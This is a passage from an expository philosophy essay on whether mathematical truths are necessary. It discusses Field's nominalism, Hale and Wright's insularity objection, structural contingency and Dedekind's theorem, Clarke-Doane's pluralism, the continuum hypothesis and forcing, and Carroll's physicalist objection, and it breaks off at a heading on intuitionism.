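Even if Field is wrong about this, the indispensability argument gives little support to step 2 of the inference, the claim that mathematics holds in every possible world. The argument treats the success of physics as evidence that numbers exist in the actual world. Someone could accept it and still think that numbers exist only contingently.

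### Why Field thinks there could have been numbers

Conservativeness is close to consistency and requires it. Logicians usually define a consistent theory either as one that has a model, which is a kind of set, or as one from which there is no proof of a contradiction, where a proof is an abstract sequence of symbols. Field can't use either definition because he does not believe in abstract objects. He instead takes logical possibility as a basic, undefined notion and calls a theory consistent if its axioms could all have been true together.

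The axioms of arithmetic imply that there are numbers. So if arithmetic is consistent, there could have been numbers. Field thinks there are none, and he concludes that their nonexistence is contingent.

This claim is about logical possibility, which is usually taken to be broader than metaphysical possibility. Field later accepted that the existence of numbers is also conceptually contingent, which means roughly that the meaning of "number" doesn't settle whether numbers exist. He contradicts step 2 only if possibilities of this kind are ways the world could really have been.

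### A contingency that depends on nothing

The philosophers Bob Hale and Crispin Wright objected that ordinary contingent facts depend on something. Astronomers can describe what would have had to happen differently for the Moon not to have formed, but nobody can say what would have had to be different for there to be a number 17. Hale and Wright developed this objection in most detail in *Nominalism and the Contingency of Abstract Objects* (1992), and they returned to it two years later, after Field had replied.

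The complaint is hard to turn into a principle. "Every contingent fact has an explanation" is too strong, because the most fundamental laws of physics presumably have none and could still have been different. Hale and Wright next consider the weaker principle that every contingent fact could have had an explanation. A law that is in fact fundamental fits this principle, because it might have followed from a deeper one. But most people also think there might have been no physical world, and the existence of a physical world could not have had an explanation, at least if physical facts can be explained only by earlier causes, because nothing physical came before the whole physical world.

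In that case, we can at least say why nobody could explain the fact. Field could perhaps do the same for numbers by pointing out that they have no causes and no place in space. Hale and Wright would answer that this description comes from a conception of numbers as existing necessarily, so a nominalist can't use it to defend their contingency.

In the final version of their argument, Hale and Wright call a contingent fact "absolutely insular" if it depends on no other contingent fact and no other contingent fact depends on it. They can think of facts with one of these features, but no uncontroversial example with both. The non-existence of 17 would have both, especially if Field's programme succeeds, because physics would then be the same whether or not 17 existed. They think Field needs to give a reason for believing in insular contingencies beyond the fact that his philosophy of mathematics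 requires them, though they do not claim to have proved that such contingencies are impossible.

Field replies that the objection confuses two meanings of "contingent". When he calls the absence of numbers contingent, he means only that their absence and their existence are both consistent, which does not imply that their absence is contingent *on* anything. He compares this to the existence of God, which is also consistent, though an atheist cannot say what conditions prevented it. If this showed that God's non-existence could not be contingent, then God would have to exist, and nobody should accept such an easy proof.

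Hale and Wright also reject the proof, but their reason is that it relies on every contingent fact being one that could have had an explanation, a principle they had already given up. They add that most facts that are contingent in Field's thin sense do have explanations, so it is reasonable to ask for one here even if there turns out to be none.

In his other reply, Field introduces an object he calls a surdon. By definition, a surdon depends on nothing, and nothing depends on it. The idea seems consistent, so surdons could exist. If there were no insular contingencies, the existence of surdons could not be contingent, so they would exist necessarily. Field thinks something must have gone wrong, particularly since one could make the same argument for surdons made of matter.

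However, supposing that there are no surdons seems just as consistent, and the same reasoning would show that they are impossible. Hale and Wright compare this with Goldbach's conjecture, whose truth and falsity also both seem conceivable. An apparently consistent description is some evidence of a real possibility, but further argument can overturn it.

This seems to answer the surdon argument, but it does not show that Field is wrong about numbers. Hale and Wright have identified something odd about his view, though how much that matters depends on whether one already expects contingent facts to form a connected system.

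### Whether a principle can guarantee that numbers exist

Hale and Wright argue from Hume's Principle that numbers exist necessarily. By this principle, the number of Fs is identical to the number of Gs if and only if the Fs and Gs pair off one to one. The apples pair off one to one with themselves, so the number of apples is identical to itself, and so that number exists. If the principle is a conceptual truth, as neo-logicists hold, then numbers seem to exist in every possible world.

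Field accepts only that if numbers exist, they satisfy Hume's Principle. To show why, he constructs a principle of the same form about God, on which the God that caused *x* is the God that caused *y* exactly when *x* and *y* are related in space and time. Any object is related to itself in this way, so the principle implies that the God that caused it exists.

Hale and Wright answer with an example from Michael Potter. One person's Member of Parliament is the same as another's exactly when the two live in the same constituency. This does not prove that any constituency has a Member, because the seat may be vacant. The principle holds only if there are Members, because people already understand a Member of Parliament to be a person elected to an office, and such a person may or may not exist. The same is true of God, whom people take to be good and all-knowing as well as the cause of things.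 Hale and Wright argue that Hume's Principle is different because "number" has no prior meaning of this kind, so collections pairing off is enough for numbers to exist.

Field would presumably say that a definition can't bring objects into existence, whatever else we mean by "definition". If he is right, the case for numbers existing in every possible world has to rest on something other than definitions.

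### The number 7 and seven pebbles

Field's contingency concerns whether certain objects exist. In a draft of May 2024, Andrew Bacon distinguishes platonic contingency, which concerns particular abstract objects, from structural contingency, which concerns the patterns themselves. As an example of platonic contingency, suppose the object that is actually the number 7 might have been a Roman emperor. If "7 is prime" is about that object, it would then have been false, because emperors are not prime.

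Even if an emperor were the number 7, seven pebbles would still form no rectangle with more than one row and more than one column. Rows of two use six pebbles or eight, rows of three use six or nine, and rows of four, five or six don't add up to seven either. Mathematics would be structurally contingent only if a pattern like this could have been different.

Structuralists think that patterns are what mathematics is about anyway. To restate "7 is prime" as a claim about a pattern, take any collection of objects *X*, with a first member *z* and a relation *s* that leads from each member to the next. Call it a number series if it meets these conditions:

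1. Every member has exactly one next member, which is also in *X*.
2. The first member does not come next after any member.
3. Different members have different next members.
4. Any property that *z* has, and that always passes from a member to the next, belongs to every member.

The last condition is the principle of induction. It rules out stray members that one could never reach from *z* by taking one step at a time. Addition and multiplication are then a matter of counting steps along the series, so "prime" makes sense for positions in it. The restated claim is

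$$\forall X\,\forall z\,\forall s\,\big(\text{Series}(X,z,s) \rightarrow \text{the member 7 steps after } z \text{ is in a prime position}\big)$$

The even numbers 0, 2, 4, … form a number series under the relation "add 2". The member seven steps after 0 is 14. The number 14 is not prime, but it is in a prime position in this series, because the seven steps cannot be divided into smaller equal groups of two or more.

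The restated claim mentions no particular object, so its truth doesn't depend on whether 7 exists or what kind of thing it is. The claim follows logically from the four conditions. It could be false only in a possible world where some series met the conditions but lacked something they logically imply, and most philosophers think there is no such world.

A world with only finitely many things contains no number series, so any claim about every number series is true there by default. This includes the false claim "7 is not prime" when it is restated as a claim about every number series. Putnam, and later Geoffrey Hellman, avoided this difficulty by talking about possible series. Hellman's version, called modal structuralism, treats a theorem as the claim that any possible number series would have a certain feature, and separately assumes that such a series is possible.

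Modal structuralism makes mathematical truths necessary almost automatically, since by the usual logic of possibility whatever is necessary is necessarily necessary. But Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne point out that it is unclear how the "could have been" in its restatements of mathematical claims relates to metaphysical possibility. If it means something wider, such as Field's logical possibility, the modal structuralist has shown that mathematics is necessary in that sense, but still has to explain what follows about metaphysical possibility.

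### Dedekind's theorem

Mathematicians can prove that 7 is prime, but they have no proof of Goldbach's conjecture and no refutation. The restated conjecture could be false of some number series and true of others, unless all such series are alike. Richard Dedekind proved in 1888 that they are. Any two number series are isomorphic, meaning that one can pair their members so that first goes with first and next goes with next. The powers of ten, for instance, form a series under "multiply by 10", and they pair with the even numbers like this:

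$$0 \leftrightarrow 1 \qquad 2 \leftrightarrow 10 \qquad 4 \leftrightarrow 100 \qquad 6 \leftrightarrow 1000 \qquad \ldots$$

The proof uses induction. The first member of each series has a partner, and if a member has a partner then the next one does too, so every member has one. The pairing preserves every arithmetical relationship between positions, so if Goldbach's conjecture holds in one series, it holds in the other.

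If logic is valid in every possible world, so is Dedekind's proof, and all number series within each world agree with one another. It does not follow that number series in different worlds agree. All drivers in Britain use the same side of the road, as do all drivers in France, but the two countries use different sides.

Arithmetic could vary in this way if different worlds had different properties. Imagine a series that runs 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, plus some stray members that no number of steps from 0 would reach. It normally fails condition 4, because the property "not a stray" belongs to 0 and passes from each member to the next but does not belong to every member. In a world without that property, or any other that separates the strays from the rest, the series would meet the condition. Every number series in that world might then have strays, and all these series would be isomorphic,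 as Dedekind proved. Some arithmetical statements that are true of our series could be false of those. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, might fail only at a stray.

### Getting from one world to another

Ruling this out requires assumptions about how possible worlds are related. Bacon considers several, including the modal logic S5, rigid properties and maximally specific possibilities.

For arithmetic, S5, which treats every possible world as possible from the standpoint of every other, is enough if a few background assumptions hold. The conditions "there are none", "there is exactly one", "there are exactly two" and so on can all be defined using only logical words, as with the two apples above. Each is defined from the one before, since there are exactly *n* + 1 apples when some apple has exactly *n* others. These conditions form a number series if conditions like them exist in every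 world whenever they exist in any, and if there could have been any finite number of things.

Now take the property of *necessarily* being one of these counting conditions. "There are none" has it, because it starts the series in every world. If one condition has the property, so does the next, because the step from each to the next is the same in every world. By induction, every counting condition has it. Writing *N* for "is a counting condition", the result is

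$$N(c) \rightarrow \Box N(c)$$

Anything that belongs to the series in one world therefore belongs to it in every other, so the counting conditions give the same arithmetic in every world. By Dedekind's theorem, every other number series in a world matches the counting conditions in that world. So all number series agree, whichever world they are in.

The real numbers need a stronger assumption. In binary notation, a real number between 0 and 1 is an endless string of 0s and 1s after the point, so it corresponds to a set of whole numbers, the positions of the 1s. A theorem like Dedekind's shows that any two structures meeting the standard axioms for the real numbers are isomorphic, but again only within a world. The argument from induction does not work here, because there are too many sets of whole numbers to arrange in a series. Even if two worlds have the same whole numbers, S5 alone does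 not guarantee that they have the same sets of them. The continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of collections of real numbers, might then be true in one world and false in another.

Rigid properties would prevent possible worlds from differing in which sets of whole numbers they contain. A property is rigid if the same things have it in every possible world. "Being Mars or Venus" is rigid, but "being a planet" is not, since Mars might have been a moon. Suppose that every property has the same instances as some rigid property. Then for any set of whole numbers in one world, some rigid property applies to exactly its members, and it applies to the same numbers in every other world. If the same properties also exist in every world, then so do the same sets of whole numbers.

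One way to construct rigid properties is to assume that there are maximally specific possibilities, which settle every question. If *w* is one of these, then "would be a planet if *w* were actual" applies to the same things in every world. Possible worlds, as philosophers normally understand them, are maximally specific. But some logicians prefer to use possibilities that leave questions open. The possibility that it is raining in Paris, for example, leaves the weather in Rome undecided. In *The Metaphysics of Possibility Semantics*, Nodelman and Zalta derive the principles of this approach within a general theory of abstract objects. This way of constructing rigid properties would fail if every possibility could be made more specific.

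Structural contingency is therefore much harder to defend for arithmetic than for the real numbers. Someone who thinks the pattern of the whole numbers could have been different has to reject either the widely accepted S5 or one of the background conditions. Someone who thinks the continuum hypothesis is contingent can keep S5 and doubt that there are enough rigid properties.

Bacon (2023) notes in *Mathematical Modality* that philosophers of set theory use kinds of possibility on which some mathematical truths are contingent, and that this conflicts with the orthodox view.

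### Whether metaphysical possibility is the widest kind

Many philosophers hold that metaphysical possibility is "absolute", meaning that anything really possible in any sense is metaphysically possible. If they are right, and if mathematics is metaphysically necessary, then mathematics could not have been different in any real sense. Clarke-Doane argues in *Modal Objectivity* (2019) that the reasons people give for ordinary claims about possibility count against this.

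He considers three reasons people think something is possible: they can conceive of it in enough detail, supposing it does not lead to a contradiction, or nothing they later learn about the actual world undermines the impression that it is possible. By these tests, you could have failed to read this sentence. But it also seems conceivable that there are no numbers, and philosophers who work through a nominalist's theory do not run into contradictions.

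Clarke-Doane uses an example about what sets would be like to answer the objection that a world without numbers makes no difference to mathematics proper, which is only about what follows *if* there are numbers or sets. Under the axiom of foundation in standard set theory, every set occurs at some stage of a process that builds sets from earlier ones, so no set contains itself. Some mathematicians have described in detail a universe of sets where this axiom fails, and their theory is consistent if standard set theory is. The claim "If some set had contained itself, there would have been a contradiction" therefore seems false, although defenders of the orthodox view must count it as true.

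The impression also persists when one learns more. Someone who thinks Hesperus could have been a different planet from Phosphorus may change their mind on learning that they are one planet. Learning that no set actually contains itself doesn't seem to change the mind of someone who thinks one could have. This differs importantly from the case of Goldbach's conjecture, where a proof would show which of two conceivable outcomes was really possible.

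The natural response is that these alternatives are only logically possible, and that logical possibility is not "real". In *Metaphysical and absolute possibility*, Clarke-Doane (2019) argues that logical possibility is real in two senses the word could have here. It isn't about anyone's knowledge or duties, and the corresponding kind of necessity implies truth, since whatever is logically necessary is true.

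Timothy Williamson adds that real, or "objective", possibility does not depend on how one describes things, so if Hesperus is Phosphorus, it is not objectively possible for them to be distinct. But one can add the necessity of identity to a system of logical possibility and still get a wider kind of possibility than the metaphysical kind, one in which you could have had different parents and there might not have been infinitely many primes. Other philosophers tie real possibility to the natures of things or, like David Lewis, to concrete worlds that exist as fully as our own. Clarke-Doane objects that only people who accept those theories could then say that metaphysical possibility is absolute, whereas many more people believe that it is.

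Peter van Inwagen's defence is that metaphysical possibility is possibility without qualification. On this view, "logically possible" is like "possible as far as the rules of chess go", which tells you little about what could happen. Clarke-Doane has found only circular arguments for this view. One could equally describe metaphysical possibility as the qualified kind, namely what logic allows given the laws of metaphysics.

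Williamson's account of possibility in *Modal Science* gives the orthodox view some support. It treats metaphysical possibility as one of a family of objective possibilities, along with physical possibility and what is practically possible right now. These belong together because each concerns what could happen rather than what anyone knows. It is less clear that the possibility of a set containing itself belongs in this family. Defenders of the orthodox view can say that the mathematicians who described such sets discovered a different structure, as the inventors of hyperbolic geometry did, rather than discovering that ordinary sets could have been different.

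Clarke-Doane concludes that there is no objective boundary between the possible and the impossible. If so, asking whether the axiom of foundation could have been false is like asking whether the parallel postulate is true as pure mathematics. The axiom could not have been false under metaphysical possibility but could have been under some wider kinds, and there is no further fact about which kind is the right one.

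A defender of step 2 can accept this, because the step concerns only metaphysical possibility. But the step is then weaker than "true everywhere" suggests.

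## The view that there are many mathematical realities

Pluralists about mathematics treat sets the way Clarke-Doane treats possibility. They take geometry as their model and hold that many rival consistent theories of sets are each true of their own part of mathematical reality, with no further fact about which theory is right.

For two thousand years, mathematicians thought Euclid had described the only geometry. In the nineteenth century, geometers at first presented the alternatives as reinterpretations of words within Euclid's system. For example, if "line" means a great circle on a sphere (a circle like the equator, which cuts the sphere in half), then any two lines meet, so there are no parallels. In *The set-theoretic multiverse*, the set theorist Joel David Hamkins (2011) describes how geometers first treated such systems as curiosities, useful for showing that the parallel postulate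 does not follow from Euclid's other axioms. After working with these systems for long enough, geometers accepted them as geometries in their own right.

It then became pointless to ask whether the parallel postulate is true in pure mathematics. One can still ask whether "line" happens to mean a Euclidean or a hyperbolic line, but Clarke-Doane calls this question boring, and mathematicians avoid it by stipulating which they mean. Pluralists think set theory is now in the same position, and their main example is the continuum hypothesis.

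### How many real numbers there are

Georg Cantor, who founded set theory, compared infinite collections by pairing off their members. The even numbers pair off with the whole numbers, so the two collections have the same size, written ℵ₀ ("aleph-nought"). Collections of this size are called countable. The real numbers are not countable. Suppose someone offers an endless list of the real numbers between 0 and 1, which begins:

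$$0.\mathbf{5}172\ldots \qquad 0.3\mathbf{3}33\ldots \qquad 0.14\mathbf{1}5\ldots$$

We can construct a new number from the first digit of the first number, the second digit of the second, and so on, by writing 4 wherever that digit is 5 and 5 everywhere else. The new number, 0.455…, differs from every number on the list in at least one place, so the list was incomplete.

The next infinite sizes after ℵ₀ are ℵ₁ and ℵ₂. The number of real numbers is written $2^{\aleph_0}$, because each real number corresponds to a set of whole numbers. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that there are as few real numbers as Cantor's proof allows:

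$$2^{\aleph_0} = \aleph_1$$

David Hilbert put the continuum hypothesis first on his list of 23 open problems in 1900. As *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) recounts, Gödel showed in 1938 that nobody can refute the hypothesis from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that nobody can prove it from them either. Both results assume that ZFC is consistent.

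Gödel described a restricted universe of sets, called L. It grows in stages, which continue beyond all the finite ones, and each stage adds only sets explicitly definable from those already present. Gödel proved that every axiom of ZFC holds in L, and so does the continuum hypothesis. Every set of whole numbers in L appears at a stage with only countably many stages before it. There are ℵ₁ such stages, and each contains only countably many sets, so L has only ℵ₁ real numbers, as the hypothesis requires. The ZFC axioms therefore cannot refute the continuum hypothesis if they are consistent, because anything they refute would be false in L.

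Cohen invented a method called forcing, which enlarges a universe instead of restricting it. It starts with a collection of sets, M, in which the ZFC axioms hold. A new real number to be added to M can be represented as an infinite string of 0s and 1s, with finite strings as partial descriptions of it. A condition on the infinite string is a "requirement" if every finite string can be extended to meet it. For example, "differs from *x*" is a requirement for every infinite string *x* in M. An infinite string that meets all the requirements definable in M is called generic, and it therefore differs from every infinite string in M. If M is countable when seen from outside, one can build a generic string by meeting the requirements one at a time.

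Cohen added ℵ₂ generic strings at once, all different from one another, along with everything that one can construct from them and the sets in M. Hamkins compares this to adding √2 to the fractions and then including every number that arithmetic yields from it. The ZFC axioms still hold in the enlarged universe, but the continuum hypothesis fails because there are now at least ℵ₂ real numbers. (Part of the proof is to check that ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ are still different sizes after the enlargement.)

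Forcing can also make the hypothesis true again, so Hamkins compares the hypothesis to a light switch. According to *Martin's Maximum++ implies Woodin's Axiom (*)* (Asperó and Schindler, 2019), ZFC is consistent with there being ℵ₂ real numbers, or ℵ₁₅₅, or any of many other infinite sizes. Set theorists have proposed "large cardinal" axioms, which assert that certain enormous sets exist, but these axioms do not settle how many real numbers there are, because they can remain true when forcing changes the answer.

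### The Benacerraf–Field challenge

If the continuum hypothesis has a definite answer that ZFC is too weak to establish, it is hard to see how anyone could find it. In 1973, Paul Benacerraf raised the general problem of how people could know about mathematical objects, which Hartry Field later reformulated. According to Clarke-Doane's *Realism, Objectivity and Evaluation*, Field lets realists assume that their mathematical beliefs are true and justified, but asks them to explain why those beliefs match the facts so well. He argues that if no explanation is possible even in principle, this undermines the beliefs.

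Scientists can at least begin to explain why perception is reliable. People's eyes respond to objects in front of them, and ancestors who saw their surroundings badly presumably left fewer descendants. But numbers and sets do not cause anything, so the senses cannot respond to them. Ash and Clarke-Doane also doubt that evolution could directly explain beliefs about numbers. An ancestor needed to know how many lions were nearby, but logic can express that, as with apples, without mentioning numbers.

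Even if mathematical truths could not have been different, people's beliefs about them could have been, so it still needs explaining how those beliefs come to be true. Clarke-Doane puts the challenge in terms of safety, where a belief is safe if the person could not easily have come to a false belief by the same method. He cites an example from Hamkins, the principle that a larger set always has more subsets than a smaller one. Many mathematicians find this principle obvious, but it is independent of ZFC, and set theorists are used to universes where it fails. If someone had used it early on to solve an important problem, it might now be a standard axiom.

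Hamkins (2024), in *How the continuum hypothesis could have been a fundamental axiom*, gives a longer example, an imagined history of calculus. Early calculus relied on infinitesimals, which are supposed to be greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. In the imagined history, Newton and Leibniz explain that infinitesimals belong to a second, larger number system that obeys the same laws as the real numbers and fills every gap between them. Abraham Robinson showed in the 1960s that calculus can work this way. Mathematicians like to prove that only one structure fits their description of a number system, as Dedekind did for the whole numbers. With the continuum hypothesis, they could prove this for the larger system too, provided that system has only as many members as there are real numbers. They might then have regarded the hypothesis as indispensable to calculus.

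Pluralists respond that there are many mathematical realities, and so more ways for mathematical beliefs to be true. Clarke-Doane quotes JC Beall's advice to make a target bigger if you have trouble hitting it. If every consistent theory of sets is true of some mathematical reality, then people who had adopted different consistent axioms would still have had true beliefs.

For this answer to work, reality must be large enough, and people's words must refer to whichever part of it makes their axioms true. Suppose that, besides sets, there are things called "shmets", which are like sets except that the axiom of choice fails for them. If a community had rejected the axiom but its word "set" had still referred to our sets, its belief would have been false. Pluralists therefore add that the community would have been talking about shmets.

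Pluralism is compatible with step 2 of the inference, since all these realities might exist in every possible world. But it affects step 4, because if any consistent axioms would have been true of something, being right about the axioms of set theory is not much evidence of an ability to track the truth.

### Three versions of pluralism

Mark Balaguer's version, which he calls full-blooded platonism, is the simplest. On this view, all the mathematical objects that could exist do exist, so any consistent theory of sets describes some of them.

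It is hard to say what pluralism adds to ordinary set theory. By a standard theorem, every consistent theory has a model, a structure of sets in which the theory's axioms hold. Someone who believes in a single universe of sets accepts this theorem but regards most such models as imitations inside that universe, much as great circles on a sphere can stand in for lines. Balaguer needs to say that each consistent theory has its own subject matter, not merely an imitation. Clarke-Doane grants that the standard language of set theory has no natural way to express this. He notes that many people think pluralism cannot be formalised, and suggests that it may be an attitude of tolerance rather than a belief.

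Hamkins starts instead with what set theorists do. They spend much of their time building universes with chosen properties and moving between them, and he thinks the simplest explanation is that those universes exist. On his "multiverse" view, there are many concepts of set, each with its own universe, and each universe is as real as believers in a single universe take theirs to be. He holds that forcing can extend any universe to a larger one, so none contains all the sets. To the objection that nothing exists outside the universe of all sets, he replies that mathematicians used to say −1 had no square root. It has none among the real numbers, but it has one in the larger system of complex numbers.

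Hamkins also proposes axioms for the multiverse. One implies that every universe, however large it seems from inside, is countable from the standpoint of another. *The Copernican Multiverse of Sets* (2020) describes a model that he and Victoria Gitman built in which such axioms are all true. The model is a collection of countable structures within ordinary set theory, so people who believe in a single universe can accept it as one more imitation inside that universe. It shows that the multiverse view is coherent if the background theory is, but not that the view is true. *Higher-Order Platonism and Multiversism* (2023) raises the related difficulty that we can describe the multiverse only from the point of view of a particular model.

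Clarke-Doane is a pluralist mainly because of the reliability challenge. He thinks mathematical realists should be realists about every intelligible structure, with an important exception for arithmetic.

### Two provers with different axioms

Suppose two automated provers both use ZFC and never misapply a rule of proof. The first also has the axiom V = L, which means that every set in the universe V belongs to Gödel's L. The second instead has an extra axiom called Martin's Maximum.

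Martin's Maximum is a forcing axiom. Such axioms express the idea that a set's collection of subsets is as rich as possible, or "as thick as possible", in the words of *Strong forcing axioms and the continuum problem* (2023). Cohen had to go outside a universe to find his generic strings, but under Martin's Maximum, for a wide class of forcing constructions, the universe already contains an object that meets any given list of ℵ₁ requirements.

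The first prover can argue as follows:

1. Every set belongs to L. (This is its extra axiom.)
2. L contains only ℵ₁ real numbers, as Gödel proved.
3. So there are ℵ₁ real numbers, and the continuum hypothesis is true.

The second prover can use a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose there are only ℵ₁ real numbers, represented as endless strings of 0s and 1s.
2. For each of these strings, "differs from this string" is a requirement, since one can always add digits until it is met. This gives ℵ₁ requirements.
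3. By Martin's Maximum, some string in the universe meets all of them.
4. That string differs from every string in the universe, including itself, which is impossible.
5. So there are more than ℵ₁ real numbers, and the continuum hypothesis is false.

The second proof is like Cantor's argument, but for a list of length ℵ₁. A longer proof from Martin's Maximum shows there are exactly ℵ₂ real numbers.

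Each prover could also verify the other's work, because both can derive "if V = L, then the continuum hypothesis is true" and "if Martin's Maximum is true, then the continuum hypothesis is false". They differ only about which axioms are true. In Columbia News' *Philosophy Professor Untangles Thorny Matters in His New Book*, Clarke-Doane says that once we choose a logic, the question of what follows from the axioms has one answer.

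A sound reasoner never asserts anything false about its subject. Pluralists hold that both provers are sound if their axioms are consistent, because the first is right about a universe with few real numbers and the second about a universe with more. People who believe in a single universe of sets hold that at most one prover is sound, and that checking the proofs will not reveal which, if either.

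### The case for a single universe

Gödel believed in a single universe and thought the independence of the continuum hypothesis showed only that mathematicians needed more axioms. In 1947 he suggested that new axioms would eventually disprove the hypothesis. Asperó and Schindler report that for at least part of his life he thought there were exactly ℵ₂ real numbers, which is also the second prover's answer.

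Many set theorists reject V = L because it seems to restrict the universe for no good reason. It rules out measurable cardinals, for instance, which are among the enormous sets described by large cardinal axioms. Asperó and Schindler also give some support to the second prover's side. Two axioms of different origins, a strengthening of Martin's Maximum and W. Hugh Woodin's axiom (*), both imply that there are ℵ₂ real numbers. For decades nobody knew whether they were compatible. Asperó and Schindler proved that the first implies the second, and they think one could argue that these are the axioms Gödel hoped for.

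Woodin once argued against the continuum hypothesis, but he now defends it using a theory of a universe called Ultimate L, which would resemble Gödel's L but could also contain the largest known large cardinals. If his current view is correct, the first prover has reached a true conclusion from a false axiom.

Hamkins thinks no new axiom will settle the continuum hypothesis. His term "dream solution" refers to a principle that everyone finds obviously true and that proves or refutes the hypothesis. But set theorists have worked for decades in universes where the hypothesis is true and in universes where it is false. He predicts that they would stop finding a principle obvious as soon as they learned that it ruled out one of these kinds of universe.

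His example is an argument by Chris Freiling. If the continuum hypothesis is true, we can arrange the real numbers in an order, different from their order of size, in which each has only countably many others before it. Freiling imagines throwing two darts at the number line. Countably many points take up no length, so the second dart will almost certainly miss every point before the first dart's point in the new order. Which dart we consider first should not matter, so the first dart will almost certainly miss every point before the second's. But if the darts land on different points, one must come before the other. Freiling concluded that the hypothesis is false.

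Few mathematicians accepted this. They objected that the argument assigns probabilities to sets too irregular to have them, and Hamkins thinks they objected quickly because they knew such sets well. Their response supports his prediction about what set theorists will accept, but familiarity with two kinds of universe does not show that both exist outside the models. Hamkins agrees that the single-universe view is coherent.

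The single-universe view is weakest when it infers from an axiom's merits that the axiom is true. Martin's Maximum gives a rich universe, and Ultimate L would give an orderly one. A believer in one universe has to explain why richness or order should be a guide to what that universe contains, which is the Benacerraf–Field challenge again.

### Why most pluralists make an exception for arithmetic

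The two provers disagree about the continuum hypothesis, but they cannot contradict each other about arithmetic if the second prover's axioms are consistent. Hamkins reports John Steel's observation that proving a statement from ZFC and V = L amounts to proving in ZFC that the statement holds in L. L has the same whole numbers as the universe around it, so an arithmetical statement holds in L exactly when it is true. Every arithmetical statement the first prover can prove therefore follows from ZFC alone, so the second can prove it too. The second can also prove some arithmetical statements that the first cannot, including one that expresses ZFC's consistency.

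Most pluralists think every question in arithmetic has a single correct answer. They need this to state their view, which is that every consistent theory is true of something. Under Gödel's numbering of proofs, saying that a theory is consistent amounts to saying that no whole number has a certain property.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows what would go wrong if arithmetic were like geometry. By this theorem, a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Let PA be the standard axioms of arithmetic and Con(PA) the arithmetical statement that they are consistent. If PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA), so adding the negation of Con(PA) produces no contradiction:

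$$\text{If PA is consistent, then so is } \text{PA} + \neg\text{Con(PA)}$$

An unrestricted pluralist must therefore say that PA + ¬Con(PA) is true of something. It holds in structures that have extra members after all the ordinary whole numbers, where one of the extra members encodes a "proof" of 0 = 1 from PA. By the ordinary meaning of "finite", this "proof" is infinitely long and so not a real proof. But if these structures are as good as the ordinary numbers, so is their version of "finite". There would then be no single answer to whether PA is consistent, and so none to which theories are consistent or which mathematical realities exist. Clarke-Doane says this would lead to "pluralism about pluralism".

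Clarke-Doane therefore defends what he calls a Kroneckerian view, after Leopold Kronecker, who said that God made the whole numbers and people made everything else. In Clarke-Doane's version, God made a unique set of integers and "myriad variations on other structures". He thinks even stating the reliability challenge requires some objective arithmetic.

Hamkins extends his view to arithmetic. Dedekind's argument that there is only one series of whole numbers relies on a background notion of set or property, and different universes of sets can have different whole numbers. Forcing leaves arithmetic unchanged, but Hamkins expects mathematicians to eventually find a method that varies arithmetic as flexibly as forcing varies set theory. Until they do, arithmetic has no close parallel to the experience of many universes that he appeals to in set theory.

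The exception brings back the Benacerraf–Field challenge. Pluralists can explain why consistent beliefs about sets are true, but Clarke-Doane acknowledges that they must also explain how people know which theories are consistent. Part of the explanation may be that a systematic search would eventually find any inconsistency, and mathematicians have used ZFC for about a century without finding one. This is useful evidence that ZFC is consistent, but it does little to rule out contradictions whose proofs are too long for anyone to write down.

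### Carroll's objection and the theorem-proving machine

Carroll thinks Clarke-Doane should give up realism about arithmetic as well. In his view, only the physical world is real, and "2 + 2 = 4" summarises facts such as what happens when someone with two apples receives two more. In *Reality Realism*, he compares ordinary addition with a version that starts again from 0 on reaching some enormous number *N*. If no collection in the universe is large enough to reach *N*, the two describe the world equally well, and he sees no further fact about which is correct. He takes a similar view of the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinity lies between the size of the set of whole numbers and that of the set of real numbers. For him, the question is only whether the physical world contains structures that such an infinity would usefully describe.

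Carroll says that scientists need a model of a formal theory that accurately represents part of reality, and do not need to know whether the theory is consistent. In his view, the strange structures in which PA has a "proof" of 0 = 1 involve a notion of finiteness that is less useful for describing our world. He is happy to believe that a machine searching for contradictions in reasonable axioms would never find one, but he regards this as a prediction about a physical object.

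Clarke-Doane replies that an inconsistent theory implies every statement, so it predicts every possible result of an experiment. If there were no plain fact about whether a physical theory is consistent, there would be none about whether an experiment had confirmed it. He also points out that the machine may never exist. The question is then what would happen if someone built it and let it run without limit, and the answer would not be about any event in the actual world.

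The first part of the reply is convincing. A theory that has a model is consistent, so Carroll's own requirement depends on facts about consistency. The second part is less decisive, because Carroll could deny that there is a fact about what an endless search would find. Clarke-Doane takes seriously the possibility that the universe is finite, but notes that even the usual definitions of "proof" and "formal theory" set no limit on length. Someone who accepts only finitely many numbers would need to replace those definitions, and Clarke-Doane thinks that how to do so is an open problem for physics as well as philosophy.

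### Whether realism and objectivity conflict

Clarke-Doane uses pluralism to argue that realism and objectivity are in tension. The existence of many mathematical realities would explain why realists' beliefs are reliable, but it would also make both sides of many disputes right. He compares this with relativity theory, in which two events can be simultaneous in one frame of reference but not in another. Each of these facts is independent of what anyone thinks, but the question of whether the events are simultaneous has no answer unless a frame is specified.

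Gödel's view was both realist and objectivist, and it is consistent despite the tension between the two positions. It conflicts with the pluralist's argument only because that view doesn't explain how people could be reliable about the one universe of sets. Given such an explanation, a realist about sets would not need to give up objectivity.

On the pluralist's account of meaning, the two provers use "set" for different things, so they do not really disagree, and it is not quite right to say that both are correct about the same question. Clarke-Doane accepts that if the axiom of choice is true of one universe, that same claim is not false in another. Pluralists reject the assumption that "Is the continuum hypothesis true?" is a definite question before anyone has said which sets it is about.

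Arithmetic is the hardest case for the claim, since Clarke-Doane is both a realist and an objectivist about it, and so cannot explain why arithmetical beliefs are reliable by saying that other beliefs would also have been true. If another explanation works for arithmetic, it may also work for sets, in which case the main argument for pluralism fails. If none works, realists already accept some unexplained reliability, and it is less clear why believers in a single universe of sets may not do the same. The pluralist's best reply is probably that arithmetic affects what a machine would do if someone ran it, whereas nobody has described a machine whose behaviour would depend on the continuum hypothesis.

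## The view that mathematics depends on minds or conventions, and whether every mind must agree

Those who believe in a single universe of sets and those who believe in many agree that mathematicians did not make the things they study. Intuitionists and conventionalists disagree, and reject step 1 of the inference, the claim that mathematical truths do not depend on any mind. Intuitionists think that mathematics consists of mental constructions, and conventionalists think that rules of language make it true.

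### Theorems as reports of a construction

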